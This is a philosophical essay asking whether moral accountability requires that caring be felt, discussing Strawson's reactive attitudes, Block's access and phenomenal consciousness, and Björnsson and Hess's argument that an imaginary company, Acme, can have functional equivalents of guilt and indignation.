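# Whether accountability requires that caring be felt

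## Accountability, moral emotion and felt experience

Moral accountability is the kind of responsibility that makes an agent a fitting target of blame, anger and demands for amends. Ordinary adults have it, but most people think that infants and dogs don't, even though both can cause harm. Philosophers disagree about what explains the difference. One common proposal is that only an agent that can care about others, and feel guilty for having failed them, is open to blame. A person who cares about a friend notices when the friend is in trouble, goes to help, and regrets it if the help comes too late. It also feels like something to be that person. The proposal leaves open whether accountability requires this felt experience, or only the noticing, helping and regretting.

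### Kinds of responsibility

A toddler who pulls down a tablecloth is responsible for the broken plates in the sense that she caused the breakage, but nobody thinks the worse of her. Moral responsibility is different, and there may be more than one kind. In 1996 Gary Watson drew an influential distinction between attributability and accountability. On his view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, an action is attributable to someone when it comes from her own values and so shows where she stands. To hold someone accountable is to demand certain conduct of her and to respond adversely when she fails to comply, and adverse treatment can be unfair in a way that a mere judgement about her values cannot. Neil Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, puts Watson's contrast in terms of sanctions, so that someone is accountable for an action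 if others can fairly sanction her for it. A man who grew up in squalor and violence may therefore act cruelly, and the cruelty may fully reflect his own values, even though it is doubtful whether others can fairly hold him to a standard he had so little chance to learn.

David Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added a third kind, and a later restatement, Shoemaker's *Blameworthy but Unblamable* (2019), ties each kind to a capacity of the agent. Attributability concerns character, and the responses that suit it are admiration and disdain. Answerability concerns judgement: an answerable agent can weigh reasons, and so can in principle reply to the question "Why did you do that?" Accountability concerns regard for other people, and gratitude and anger are the responses that go with it. (Shoemaker files the general capacity to care about things under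 character. The caring at issue in debates about blame is concern for other people, which is close to what he calls regard.)

Shoemaker illustrates the difference between answerability and accountability with a marriage. Every year Martha hints at the anniversary present she would like, and every year George misses the hints and gives her carnations, the flowers she likes least. Eventually she stops hinting. She is disappointed in him, but she does not resent him or seek to sanction him. In another version, Martha finds proof that George has been having several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. On Shoemaker's reading, the carnations leave George answerable for what he evidently considers important, while the affairs make him accountable because they violate a demand that defines the marriage.

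Angela Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply that borrows Shoemaker's title, argues that there is only answerability, and that how strongly people respond varies with the gravity of the failure. Suppose Martha loses her temper about the carnations and asks George, with evident resentment, why he bothers. Nothing about George has changed, so it is hard to see how he could have acquired a new kind of responsibility. This is a good objection to any view that identifies the kind of responsibility by the other party's reaction. It is weaker against a view that distinguishes kinds of responsibility by the capacities they require, because an agent might have one capacity and lack another. Shoemaker's example is the psychopath, who may be cruel and deserve disdain for it, but who lacks the empathy on which regard for others depends.

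This disagreement is about more than terminology. If Smith is right, an agent answerable for its evaluative judgements already meets the basic condition for every sort of moral response, including resentment. Shoemaker thinks accountability has its own emotional condition, that the agent must be able to see and feel other people's projects as those people do.

### Resentment, guilt and the quality of a will

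The idea that emotion is central to accountability owes most to P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1963). Strawson thought that philosophers of his day who justified blame by its usefulness in regulating behaviour left out what people are doing when they hold one another responsible. He began with the example of a man who treads on someone's hand. It may hurt just as much if the man slipped while trying to help as if he acted in contempt, but only the contempt arouses real resentment. The resentment is a reaction to the quality of his will, meaning the regard or disregard for others that his action expresses.

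Strawson called resentment and related responses, such as gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings, the reactive attitudes. They vary with a person's role in the situation. The injured party feels resentment, a bystander feels indignation on the victim's behalf, and the wrongdoer ideally feels guilt or remorse, which Strawson called self-reactive attitudes. He thought all of these attitudes reflect the same demand that people show one another a reasonable degree of goodwill.

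Two kinds of plea can calm resentment. Watson later called pleas such as "He didn't mean to" and "He was pushed" excuses. They show that the injury expressed no ill will, but the agent still counts as a responsible person. "He's only a child" is an exemption, a plea for others to stop making the ordinary demand of this agent, for a time or for good. They would instead take what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which they manage, treat or train him, and "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him".

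Exemption from accountability comes in degrees. Parents can neither treat a small child as a full partner in moral life nor merely manage her. As she grows, Strawson writes, "Rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances." The dispute here is about the full accountability reached at the end of that process, which leaves an agent open to the whole range of moral assessments and reactions. The question is whether a lack of feeling exempts an agent from it.

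Strawson mentioned, almost in passing, an agent "wholly impervious to the self-reactive attitudes", who never feels guilt, compunction or obligation. He observed that people tend to stop seeing such an agent as morally responsible. Many of his followers have made the capacity for these feelings a condition of responsibility, usually by arguing that blame is a form of communication. To express resentment is to address a demand to someone, and Watson argued that a demand makes sense only if its target can understand it. Michael McKenna went further. As Shoemaker reconstructs his argument, the message is emotional, so the recipient must be fluent in the language of the emotions. Someone who could not resent others could not grasp what they demand of him when they resent him, or respond with guilt or regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other philosophers who explain blameworthiness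 directly through the appropriateness of guilt. On views like these, an agent with no capacity for guilt does not seem to be an appropriate target of blame.

Gideon Rosen holds that resentment contains the thought that the other person "showed an objectionable pattern of concern". Nobody resents a falling branch for having no concern for the person underneath, because a branch is incapable of concern. If blame responds to a deficiency of concern, then, it seems to presuppose an agent capable of caring. Caring in this sense is a lasting concern for someone or something, which shows in what the agent notices, what moves it, and how it responds emotionally when things go well or badly for whatever it cares about.

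Smith and several others reject the view that accountability requires caring and guilt. They understand blame as a form of protest, which can be legitimate even when the wrongdoer is unable to take it in. But the view is widespread, so it matters what "caring" and "guilt" mean. Strawson often wrote of feeling bound, feeling compunction and feeling guilty. When we say that someone feels guilty, we usually mean both that she is going through a certain process of self-correction and that it hurts. Distinguishing the two requires some vocabulary from the philosophy of mind.

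### Experience, access and function

The standard terms come from Ned Block's *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with tasting coffee or having a toothache. Block conceded that he could not define this without circularity, and that the best anyone can do is offer synonyms and point to examples. Access consciousness concerns what an agent can do with information. In Block's definition, a state is access conscious if a representation of its content is "poised" for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Daniel Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* draws attention to "poised" as the key word in this definition.

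Block built his argument on blindsight. Damage to the primary visual cortex leaves some patients with a region of the visual field in which they report seeing nothing. If an experimenter presents a vertical line there, the patient says he saw nothing, but when pressed to guess whether the line was vertical or horizontal, he is right far more often than chance would predict. Yet he makes no spontaneous use of the information. In a somewhat idealised example, a thirsty patient does not reach for a glass of water in his blind field. Block argued that the case cannot show that the lack of experience explains this failure to use the information, because the patient also lacks access to it.

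The same problem arises when reasoning about caring from human cases. In people, the feeling of caring and the functions of caring usually occur together, and someone who feels nothing for others and also treats them badly lacks both. His case alone cannot show which deficiency, if either, exempts him from accountability.

Access consciousness is one example of a functional state, which is any state with the right causes and effects, regardless of what it is made of or how it feels. A clock is similarly anything that keeps time, whether by springs or by quartz. Many philosophers treat ordinary mental states in this way. Jen Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, gives the example of Kaitlyn, who believes that Switzerland is a country. Believing this doesn't feel like anything to Kaitlyn, and on most days she never thinks about it, but the belief still affects what she does,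 as when she packs her passport for Zurich. Desire is a harder case because some theories make pleasure part of it. Semler adopts a popular rival account, on which a desire is what combines with beliefs to produce action.

If every mental state were like Kaitlyn's belief, an agent could have a complete mental life and feel nothing. Philosophers call the extreme case a zombie, an imagined being that functions exactly as a person does but has no experience. A zombie that touches a hot stove screams and pulls its hand away but feels no pain. The idea is useful even if no zombies exist, because it lets philosophers remove feeling, keep everything else the same, and ask whether a given moral status would be lost too.

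Whether such a being is possible is a separate question. Block thought too little was known about the nature of experience to say whether a substitute without it could serve the same function. He also gave the example of a computer that runs on water pressure. It stops without water, but an electrical computer might carry out the same computations with none. Felt experience could likewise be essential to how human beings care about one another without being essential to caring as such.

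### Three questions and a fourth

The issue divides into three questions. The first is whether accountability requires caring. The second is whether caring is by nature felt, so that nothing without experience could care, however it behaved. The third is whether accountability requires the feeling itself.

Answering yes to the first two questions does not settle the third. If accountability requires caring and all caring is felt, then every accountable agent feels, but accountability may not require the feeling itself. Similarly, if a recipe requires sugar, and all sugar contains calories, it does not follow that the dish needs calories. If the sugar is there only to sweeten, a calorie-free sweetener will do, but if it also has to caramelise, the sweetener may ruin the dish. Whether accountability requires felt caring likewise depends on why it was thought to require caring. Those reasons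 may support a demand for caring itself, feeling included, or only for something that serves the same function. Answering no to the second question does not settle the third either, because unfelt caring might be possible and still fall short of what we can properly demand of a wrongdoer we resent.

All three questions concern capacities, as Semler is careful to note. A father still cares about his daughter while he is fast asleep, and people often act well or badly without being conscious of their reasons at the time. Such cases show at most that experience need not accompany each exercise of moral agency. They leave open whether an agent that never had any experience could be a moral agent.

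A fourth question, whether others can wrong a being, is easy to confuse with these. *Consciousness and Morality* (Shepherd and Levy 2020) discusses it under the name of moral status and keeps it separate from responsibility. Someone who hurts a newborn for fun wrongs her, for example, though she is not accountable for anything. Shepherd and Levy disagree about how moral status depends on consciousness. One view grounds it in felt states, since suffering seems bad in itself. Levy has argued that a serious interest in staying alive depends on access consciousness, because a being needs information available to thought before it can make plans or care how its life goes. Whichever view is right, an agent could be accountable for what it does to others even if nothing done to it could hurt.

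The dispute over whether accountability requires felt caring has two broad camps. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argued in 2017 that accountability requires the functional capacities involved in caring and guilt, but not the feelings. Their argument concerned corporate agents, organisations whose aims and commitments can differ from those of their members. Semler defends a similar conclusion about agents that contain no consciousness at all, such as a sophisticated robot. The opposing camp includes Shoemaker, who denies that companies as they now exist can be fitting targets of angry blame, and several critics of artificial moral agency whom Semler cites. One of these critics, Raffaele Rodogno, holds that understanding moral wrongness requires experiencing moral emotions. Both camps accept that caring and guilt come with feelings in human beings. They disagree about whether an agent that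 lacked the feelings but had all the other capacities could be accountable.

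## The argument that the feel of caring adds nothing required

A company can have policies against harming people and follow them reliably. In *Affectivity, Moral Agency, and Corporate-Human Relations* (2008), the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen worried that this falls short of caring. She suggested that moral agency might require the capacity to care about others, or about the moral quality of one's own actions, and companies seem to lack it. A manufacturer that recalls every faulty heater is doing the right thing, but it isn't obvious that the manufacturer cares whether anyone's house burns down. Tollefsen tried to answer this worry by pointing out that employees can feel emotions about what their company has done, but she admitted that this is not quite the same as the company having those emotions.

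Rich (2016), in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, names Elizabeth Wolgast, Larry May and Michael McKenna as philosophers who base moral capacity on emotional capacity and conclude that companies do not have enough of it. Peter French, an early and influential defender of companies as moral agents, at first thought that a company could belong to the moral community without any emotional states. According to Rich, he later changed his mind and proposed that a company's rules might turn certain statements by the right employees into attitudes of the company.

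In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, Björnsson and Hess (2017) find it reasonable to suppose that a fully accountable agent must in some sense be able to care, and they ask which aspects of caring accountability requires. They do not answer Tollefsen by arguing that companies have emotions, as Rich does, or by denying that moral agency has anything to do with caring. Their direct reply to Tollefsen is one paragraph near the end of the paper. It depends on a much longer argument about guilt and indignation, which itself depends on an account of how a company can believe or want anything.

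### From beliefs to emotions

Björnsson and Hess imagine a company called Acme, a small maker of industrial chemicals. Acme has positions about the world, such as that new products are a good way to increase profit. Its goals include being profitable and environmentally responsible. When Acme's board considers whether to start making steel additives, the directors reason and vote based on Acme's commitments rather than their personal feelings about steel additives. A director who loves the local river may still vote to rank profit above the environment, because those are Acme's priorities. The staff then carry out the plan, whatever they privately think of it.

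This gives Acme a state that works like a belief. It responds to evidence, fits with Acme's other commitments, and guides what Acme does. Björnsson and Hess call such a state the "rational equivalent" of a belief. They suspect that it is a belief according to several standard theories, but their argument doesn't depend on that.

The method is to describe beliefs, desires and the control of action by their functions, argue that rational agency needs only states with those functions, and then show that an organisation can contain structures that perform those functions. The argument then repeats these steps for the reactive attitudes.

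In the second round, Björnsson and Hess look for a feature that is closely associated with guilt or indignation, that full moral agency might require, and that companies cannot have. Only such a feature would rule companies out as full moral agents. If there isn't one, companies can have "moral equivalents" of these emotions, states with every aspect of the emotion that moral agency requires. This argument doesn't need a theory of what guilt is, because some essential features of guilt might be irrelevant to moral agency, while moral agency might require something that merely tends to accompany guilt. Björnsson and Hess therefore need not take sides on whether an emotion is the same as the experience of it. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio distinguishes an emotion such as fear, which he takes to be a set of bodily and cognitive reactions, from the feeling of fear, which is the experience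 of those reactions. Other theorists identify the emotion with the experience.

Björnsson and Hess had already applied the same test to consciousness. An accountable agent plausibly has to combine information from many sources and make it available for controlling its actions, which is close to what Block called access consciousness. Companies do this when they circulate reports among departments, managers and the board. Björnsson and Hess see no reason why accountability should also require the purely qualitative side of consciousness, what it is like to have an experience.

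They concede that this is harder to accept for guilt than for belief. People commonly understand guilt as a feeling, but few would call the belief that Switzerland is a country a feeling. Feeling guilty also seems to crowd out calculation and keep a wrongdoer's mind on what she did. And guilt hurts, which may be part of what an indignant person wants from it. They reply that an organisation in the equivalent state undergoes a disruption it wants to avoid, which can serve as well as pain.

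### What guilt and indignation involve

Björnsson and Hess list five features of indignation:

1. The belief that an agent is to blame for something bad, because it came from the agent's ill will or lack of proper regard.
2. Attention to the agent's blameworthiness.
3. Anger at the agent, which brings a readiness for aggressive action and a certain insensitivity to danger.
4. A disposition to hold the agent responsible by expressing the anger, by openly keeping a distance or by punishing. This disposition weakens when the agent shows guilt and a willingness to change, and it grows when the agent does not.
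5. A sense that the anger is justified, where the anger is also at least partly non-strategic.

A non-strategic response is triggered by the moral fact itself rather than by the expected benefits of responding. Björnsson and Hess borrow an example from Stephen Darwall. If I learn that the man who injured me acted under extreme duress, my indignation fades. I may decide to keep quiet if I learn that confronting him will only provoke him further, but I will be about as indignant as before.

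Guilt has a matching structure, with six features because the disposition to change one's ways is listed separately. Indignation is a demand that the wrongdoer respect certain values, and guilt disposes the wrongdoer to start respecting them and to accept the consequences of not having done so. This explains why a fitting target of indignation would need to be capable of guilt.

To show that a company could meet the demand, Björnsson and Hess continue the story of Acme. The new product line is very profitable when a competitor, B-Corp, publishes a detailed accusation that Acme has polluted the river beside its plant. After a public outcry, Acme quickly investigates and finds that the line does use the polluting chemicals, that its design left out safety measures that would have prevented contamination, and that it has been consuming more solvent than it should. The table lists the features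 of guilt beside what Acme does next.

| Feature of guilt | What happens at Acme |
|---|---|
| Belief that one is to blame for something bad, through ill will or lack of regard | The board reviews the findings and votes unanimously that Acme is responsible for the pollution |
| Attention to one's own blameworthiness | Acme hires a consultant to find out what contributed to the pollution |
| Sadness and regret, perhaps with anger at oneself, and a readiness to submit | Acme officially reprimands the managers behind the new line and becomes cooperative to the point of obsequiousness on other environmental matters |
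| Disposition to express regret, accept harsh treatment, and compensate or do penance | Acme apologises, donates to environmental causes connected with the river, and begins the expensive assessment that must precede a clean-up |
| Disposition to change one's ways and to show that one is willing to | Acme sets out to correct the faults that the consultant identifies, and its staff grow more careful about environmental risks until care becomes the norm |
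| Sense that these reactions are appropriate, where they are also partly non-strategic | Acme holds that apologising and compensating is what one does when one is responsible for harm, even at some cost |

Some rows fit better than others. The board's vote is a clear counterpart of a belief, but nothing at Acme corresponds to sadness except a focus on the failure and a submissive manner. In the last row, Björnsson and Hess's own list has the guilty party's reactions "felt to be appropriate", whereas Acme has a position about what is appropriate. So the fit is loosest where the original list mentions feeling. That is not a problem for Björnsson and Hess if the feeling is dispensable, as they mean to argue. But the table cannot establish that it is dispensable, since a reader who thinks that sadness matters will find it missing.

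Acme's consultants then finish a more thorough investigation and conclude that the pollution came from B-Corp's nearby plant, and that B-Corp had probably accused Acme to avoid the blame. Acme withdraws its apologies, publishes the findings and begins to consider how to retaliate, and the proposals escalate as B-Corp denies responsibility. These responses have the features of indignation. Acme's earlier reaction was therefore mistaken guilt, like that of people who wrongly believe they have hurt someone.

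None of this depends on what Acme's employees feel. Many of them may think all along that the accusation is false, and they can still draft the apology and pay for the clean-up, just as they could work on a product that they expected to flop. Björnsson and Hess insist on the point because they want to show that Acme itself can react with guilt. LeBar (2019) says that this is the burden their case must discharge: it is the collective, and not its human members, that must turn out to have the relevant properties. (They do grant that a company's guilt would normally run deeper if its members shared it.)

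### Could Acme's guilt be anything but strategic?

The last row of the table matters most to the argument. A company that apologises only to protect its share price shows no regard for the people it harmed. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm give an example in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*. In April 2017 David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, was seriously injured when he was forcibly removed from a United Airlines flight. The airline first tried to blame him, which led to talk of a boycott, and then apologised. A communications specialist called the apology "back-against-the-wall, through-gritted-teeth". Anyone who suspects that all corporate remorse is like this will conclude that companies are never moved by their own wrongdoing, only by its consequences for them.

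Björnsson and Hess take the suspicion seriously. They reject the philosopher Bill Wringe's suggestion that a group's reasons are best inferred from its actions, because a calculating agent could sometimes behave just like a guilty one. They answer that Acme may have first adopted its policy of taking responsibility partly for its image, but once the policy is in place, the finding that Acme is responsible is enough to trigger the apology. Nobody has to work out whether apologising will benefit the company. Human guilt may have a similar history. Even if evolution or upbringing gave people a sense of guilt because it was useful, a person can still apologise simply because they recognise that they did wrong.

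Concern for image can also influence how Acme makes its donations, since guilt has to be only partly non-strategic. A cynic will object that the donations in the story are "highly publicized", but it would be odd to hold companies to a higher standard of purity than people. *Corporate Moral Credit* similarly argues that a company can deserve moral credit while also caring about its profits. Motives still matter on that view, for a reason that goes back to Strawson. People adjust their trust and gratitude to what they take another party's motives to be, and they seem to do so with companies as well as with friends.

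Larry May's objection is more fundamental, because it would apply even to a company with the best intentions. In May's view, as Rich reports it, a company is an organisation built around business goals, and its directors judge its actions by how well they serve those goals. A director's moral scruples remain the director's own. They could enter the company's reasoning only as a means to its goals, and then they would no longer be scruples. Rich replies that May has assumed that a company's goals cannot themselves be moral. Most conscientious people also have goals, and much of their moral reflection is about how to pursue them decently. This seems right as far as it goes. If Acme's commitments can include making steel additives, there is no obvious reason why they cannot also include not poisoning people, as an end in itself.

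The Acme story does not test whether the company is acting strategically, because everything in it follows a public outcry, when a strategic company and a non-strategic one would have behaved much alike. A better test would be whether the policy still operated if Acme's own auditor discovered a leak that no outsider could ever trace. Björnsson and Hess can reply that they only need to show that a company could be built whose policy would still operate in that case. Policies, assigned tasks, training and corporate culture keep staff working towards profit when nobody is looking, and in their view the same mechanisms can keep staff working towards anything else the company is committed to.

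### Three conditions on caring

Björnsson and Hess then turn to Tollefsen. They suggest that, as far as caring goes, moral agency plausibly requires three capacities. The agent must be able to recognise morally relevant features of a situation, including the presence of things to care about, such as other agents, sentient beings, the environment or the quality of its own conduct. It must respond to these features non-strategically. And when it recognises that it has not responded adequately, it must be disposed to examine itself and adjust its priorities.

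The heater manufacturer shows how these conditions go beyond good behaviour. Suppose it recalls faulty heaters because its lawyers calculate that lawsuits would cost more than a recall. It recognises the danger, but its response is strategic, and it would leave the heaters in people's homes if lawsuits cost less. Now suppose the company follows its recall policy regardless of cost, but changes nothing when a family dies because of a fault the policy didn't cover. It then meets the second condition but not the third. Most people would say that neither company really cared. It would be harder to say this of a company that met all three conditions, as Björnsson and Hess think Acme does. Acme can hire people who are good at spotting likely violations and give them authority, just as it hires people who are good at spotting a market. It can act on what they find because it is committed to doing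 so, and it has rearranged its priorities by the end of the pollution affair.

If an agent has the three capacities, Björnsson and Hess find no reason to think that how its caring feels "would add anything required for fully fledged accountability". They leave open whether the capacities they discuss are enough for accountability. If accountability also requires a special kind of freedom, for example, Acme would need that too. They conclude only that the need for caring does not exclude an agent that feels nothing.

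### The argument in numbered steps

Laid out in full, the reasoning looks something like this:

1. A fully accountable agent must, in some sense, be able to care.
2. What full accountability plausibly requires by way of caring is the capacity to recognise what matters morally, to respond to it non-strategically, and to correct oneself after failing.
3. An agent can have these three capacities without feeling anything.
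4. Nobody has identified anything further that the feel of caring contributes and that full accountability requires.
5. So full accountability does not require the feel of caring.

If the second premise means only that these three capacities are among the requirements, the conclusion does not follow. To get a licence, a learner driver must know the rules of the road and be able to handle a car. She can do both, and her brother cannot think of anything else she needs, but she may still have to pass an eyesight test. Similarly, the fourth premise covers only the requirements people have identified so far, and accountability may have others.

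The argument becomes valid if the fourth premise is replaced with the stronger claim that full accountability requires nothing from caring beyond the three capacities. If accountability did require the feel of caring, the feel would have to be either a further requirement, which the stronger claim rules out, or an inevitable accompaniment of one of the capacities, which the third premise rules out. But the stronger claim is very nearly the thing in dispute. A philosopher who shares Tollefsen's worry thinks that there is more to caring than the three capacities, and will not accept the claim without a reason.

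After arguing that a company can have the capacities that go with guilt, Björnsson and Hess write that "the burden shifts to the skeptic" to explain what necessary role is left for purely qualitative aspects to play. They know this does not prove that the feeling is unnecessary, only that the skeptic now owes a reason for requiring it. That demand can be fair. If a critic accepts that Acme notices the harm, responds to it for its own sake and reforms itself, but objects that Acme doesn't feel anything, it is natural to ask why that matters. "Because people feel things" would be a poor answer, since people also have features, such as faces, that accountability does not require.

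The harder people have looked for a reason why accountability requires felt caring, the more their failure to find one suggests that there is none. Björnsson and Hess considered whether feelings direct an agent's attention to moral facts, whether they supply a kind of motivation that calculation cannot (both ideas come from Paul Russell's work on moral sense), and whether guilt has to be painful to satisfy the people who demand it. These are the most obvious proposals, and the fact that each has a reply is some evidence that no such reason exists.

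There are two reasons not to give this argument too much weight. First, critics have since suggested other capacities that may require feeling. Morrison and colleagues report that Shoemaker accepts that guilt can have functional analogues but denies this of remorse, which he understands as a painful acknowledgement, from the victim's perspective, of what one did. If he is right, the list of capacities was incomplete. Second, Björnsson and Hess ask the sceptic what role remains for feeling to play, and a role is a function. An unfelt mechanism might also be able to perform any function the sceptic names, and Björnsson and Hess can then look for that mechanism. A sceptic who thinks that feeling matters in itself, and not for anything it does, has no role to name. That view may be wrong, but examining what feelings do would not show that it is.

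The sceptic can also try to shift the burden of proof back. The practice of blame developed among creatures who feel, so the sceptic might say that anyone who wants to extend it to agents without feelings should explain why the difference is harmless. It is hard to see how to settle which side bears the burden, but not much depends on it, because that doesn't change whether accountability requires feeling.

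### What "adds nothing" could mean

The phrase "adds nothing" can express at least three different claims, and Björnsson and Hess need only one of them.

The claim that the feel of caring adds nothing required might mean that the feeling has no effects. If a person stopped feeling the hurt of a guilty conscience but was otherwise unchanged, she would act just as she does now. This is a controversial thesis about the mind, and Björnsson and Hess do not rely on it. They are willing to suppose that feelings of guilt drive human apologies, but add that policies and training might drive Acme's apologies.

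Björnsson and Hess do not deny that feeling can teach something about being hurt or betrayed that cannot be learned any other way. Someone who has lost a child, for example, may understand another parent's grief in a way that nobody else can. They could accept this and still maintain that an agent without that understanding can learn by other means everything it needs to know to treat people properly. They would be in difficulty only if accountability required some knowledge that nothing but feeling could provide.

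The third meaning is that feeling is no part of what makes an agent accountable. This is the claim they are making, and it neither implies the other two nor follows from them. In many legal systems, for example, a will needs witnesses. An unwitnessed document might tell the family just as much about the dead woman's wishes, and they might divide her things the same way. The witnesses would then add no information and have no effect on the division, but the will would not be valid without them. Ink does have an effect, since it puts the words on the page, but a valid will doesn't require it because printer's toner would work just as well.

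Björnsson and Hess think that the feel of caring may do a great deal in human beings, but that something else could do the same in another kind of agent. A critic could object that there is no adequate substitute, so an agent without feeling would always notice less or care less reliably. Or a critic could argue that accountability requires feeling itself, so an agent without it would not be accountable even if it noticed and did everything that a caring person would. Evidence about how feelings affect behaviour bears on the first objection but hardly at all on the second.

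### Two conditionals, and how to run them backwards

Björnsson and Hess call their conclusion "doubly conditional". The first condition, a philosophical one, is that the functional method shows that companies can have the equivalents of beliefs and desires. If it does, they claim, it also shows that companies can have the equivalents of guilt and indignation. They do not argue that companies are agents. Acme reaches its view that it is guilty in the same way it reached its view that steel additives would sell, and it would be strange to accept one as Acme's own and reject the other without explanation.

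The second condition is empirical, since Acme is imaginary and real companies may not resemble it. Björnsson and Hess say they cannot defend their assumptions about how real companies work in the paper, but they regard them as well confirmed and refer to the cases in Kenneth Goodpaster's book *Conscience and Corporate Culture* (2007). McKenna has found it highly doubtful that actual companies are sensitive to a wide enough range of reasons. Björnsson and Hess respond that a company can draw on everything its human members can notice and understand, and still be a distinct agent.

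*Are Corporations Like Psychopaths?* (Schwenkenbecher, 2024) examines a mining disaster that suggests having such people to draw on is not enough. On 24 May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto blew up two rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia to expand an iron ore mine. Humans had used the shelters for 46,000 years, and the gorge is sacred to its traditional owners, the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people. Rio Tinto had legal permission. It also had a survey report, which it had commissioned, classing the shelters as being of the "highest archaeological significance". After public outrage and a parliamentary inquiry, the company apologised without reservation, and its chief executive and several other senior executives stood down.

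So somebody had recognised what mattered, on the company's behalf and at its expense, but this made no difference until the shelters were gone. This doesn't show that Rio Tinto was incapable of caring, since a capacity can go unexercised, and people too sometimes ignore what they know. The later apology doesn't settle whether it could care either, because a purely strategic company would also have apologised. Schwenkenbecher argues instead that companies are largely responsible for their own internal structures, including those that determine whether important information reaches the people making a decision. A company therefore can't use its own bad organisation as an excuse. Björnsson and Hess make a related point about companies that lack Acme's mechanisms. Such companies can often acquire them more easily than a person with a diminished capacity for moral emotion could acquire a fuller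 one, and public anger may prompt them to do so. Being angry with them can make sense as a way of helping to create an accountable agent, much as Strawson thought that parents' half-serious demands help to turn a child into one.

The first conditional is open to a more radical response. If companies have beliefs and desires, the conditional implies that they can have the equivalent of guilt. But someone who finds corporate guilt absurd can accept the conditional and conclude that the method used to attribute beliefs and desires to companies must be faulty. Both inferences are valid. Björnsson and Hess acknowledge that some readers might take their argument as a reductio ad absurdum of functionalist thinking about moral agency.

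It may still be right to blame a company. In *Collective Agents as Moral Actors*, Hormio (2024) argues that companies can be fully responsible without being moral agents. On this view, moral agency involves being able to grasp new moral considerations and apply them to new situations, and a company's members do that. But a company can still maintain and express moral positions of its own. Hormio imagines an online retailer called Atlantis, which pays low wages and lets its warehouse workers ruin their backs. Its conduct expresses the view that they are not worth more, and they can rightly resent that. If Hormio is right, the first step of the numbered argument is false for companies, because they can be responsible whether or not they are able to care. That would make Björnsson and Hess's defence of corporate blame unnecessary, but it would not show that caring needs to be felt.

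*Zombies Incorporated* argues backward from moral judgements that nearly everyone shares. If a man drives a gas-guzzling car and spreads misinformation about the climate, he may deserve some anger, but it would be monstrous to kill or mutilate him. If a coal company does the same amount of damage, it seems appropriate to shut it down or break it up. No one thinks a company should have a vote, or that its desire to keep its earnings should count for as much as its workers' equally strong desire for a raise. We owe agents with minds like ours a kind of concern that we do not owe companies. The paper concludes that companies do not have minds like ours, and that it is more reasonable to give up an ambitious theory of corporate agency than these judgements.

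This objection to Björnsson and Hess falls short because the judgements are about what we owe to companies, while their claim is about what companies owe to us. They deny that their claim commits them to saying we owe companies anything similar. One could agree that it is fine to dissolve a coal company and still hold it to account for what it did. They also never said that Acme has a mind like ours, only that it has the equivalents of certain states.

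*Zombies Incorporated* offers a more threatening explanation, which is that companies lack minds like ours because they lack experience, and that nothing can be a mental state unless it is at least possible to experience it. Acme would then be a kind of zombie, with states that imitate belief and guilt without being either. This challenges the method itself. But if this is right, Acme also has no belief that steel additives will sell, just as it has no guilt about the river. A critic who thinks companies have plans and opinions but cannot care therefore needs a different objection.

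Even a successful attack on corporate agency might not settle whether accountability requires that caring be felt. Suppose the attack worked because a company is too loose a collection of people to have a point of view. Acme would then be a bad example, but a unified agent with all three capacities and no experience could be a better one. To rule out every such example, the critic has to defend the stronger thesis that a being that cannot feel cannot care or have any other state of mind.

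## Whether caring and emotion are by nature felt

Someone who accepts that beliefs need not feel like anything may still think that caring must. Kaitlyn can believe that Switzerland is a country without any experience of believing it, but it seems she could not worry about a sick friend without feeling something. A philosopher might therefore credit a company with opinions about steel additives and still deny that anything matters to it. Whether that position makes sense depends on what caring is, which philosophers explain in quite different ways.

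### What it is to care

Harry Frankfurt distinguished caring from wanting. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he describes a man who plans to go to a concert until a friend asks him for a favour that evening. The man helps gladly and would still like to hear the music, but missing it isn't important to him, so he wants to go but doesn't care about going. Frankfurt thought the man lacks a commitment to his own desire. If he cared about the concert, he would want to keep wanting to go, and he would resist if that desire began to fade. On this account, caring is a way of organising one's will over time. Warm or anxious feelings usually come with it but aren't part of the definition, and Frankfurt thought the same was true of love.

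In an earlier essay, *On the Necessity of Ideals*, Frankfurt imagines a mother who decides, after careful thought, to give up her child for adoption, but can't go through with it when the moment comes. Frankfurt thinks she has reached a limit of her own will, although it would be natural to say that feeling overcame her decision. On his account, she cannot bring herself to give up the child, and she does not want to be able to.

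An agent that felt nothing could apparently care in Frankfurt's sense. Björnsson and Hess credit Acme, their imaginary chemical company, with positions about its own commitments as well as about the world. If Acme resolved to keep its commitment to the river, and set up an office to stop that commitment from lapsing whenever profits fell, it would have roughly the structure Frankfurt describes.

But the structure does not seem to be enough. A man might resolve to go on wanting his brother to succeed, and work hard for it, yet be neither pleased when his brother does well nor troubled when he fails. He is loyal, but it would be odd to say that he cares. The structure may not be necessary either. A woman may think her attachment to her former husband foolish and wish it would go away. But if news of his illness alarms her and news of his recovery relieves her, she still cares about him.

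Cases like these favour an account based on emotion. In *Caring, Identification, and Agency* (2003), Shoemaker proposed that to say someone cares about a thing is just to refer to the emotional reactions she is disposed to have as it does well or badly. Agnieszka Jaworska, in *Caring and Internality* (2007), also describes caring as a pattern of emotions and desires: joy when the person or thing flourishes, distress at its setbacks, anger at anyone who harms it, and a wish to help. Jaworska points out that small children show such patterns long before they can take a stand on their own desires, which is a difficulty for Frankfurt's account.

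Neither definition mentions experience separately. A disposition is not an experience, so a father still cares about his daughter while he sleeps. Caring requires experience only if the emotions themselves have to be felt. If grief is by nature a feeling, an agent that never feels cannot be disposed to grieve, and so cannot care. But if a functional state can be grief, an agent could have the whole pattern of reactions without feeling any of them. Shoemaker and Jaworska clearly have ordinary, feeling people in mind, but their addition to Frankfurt's account is that a person's reactions follow the fortunes of what they care about.

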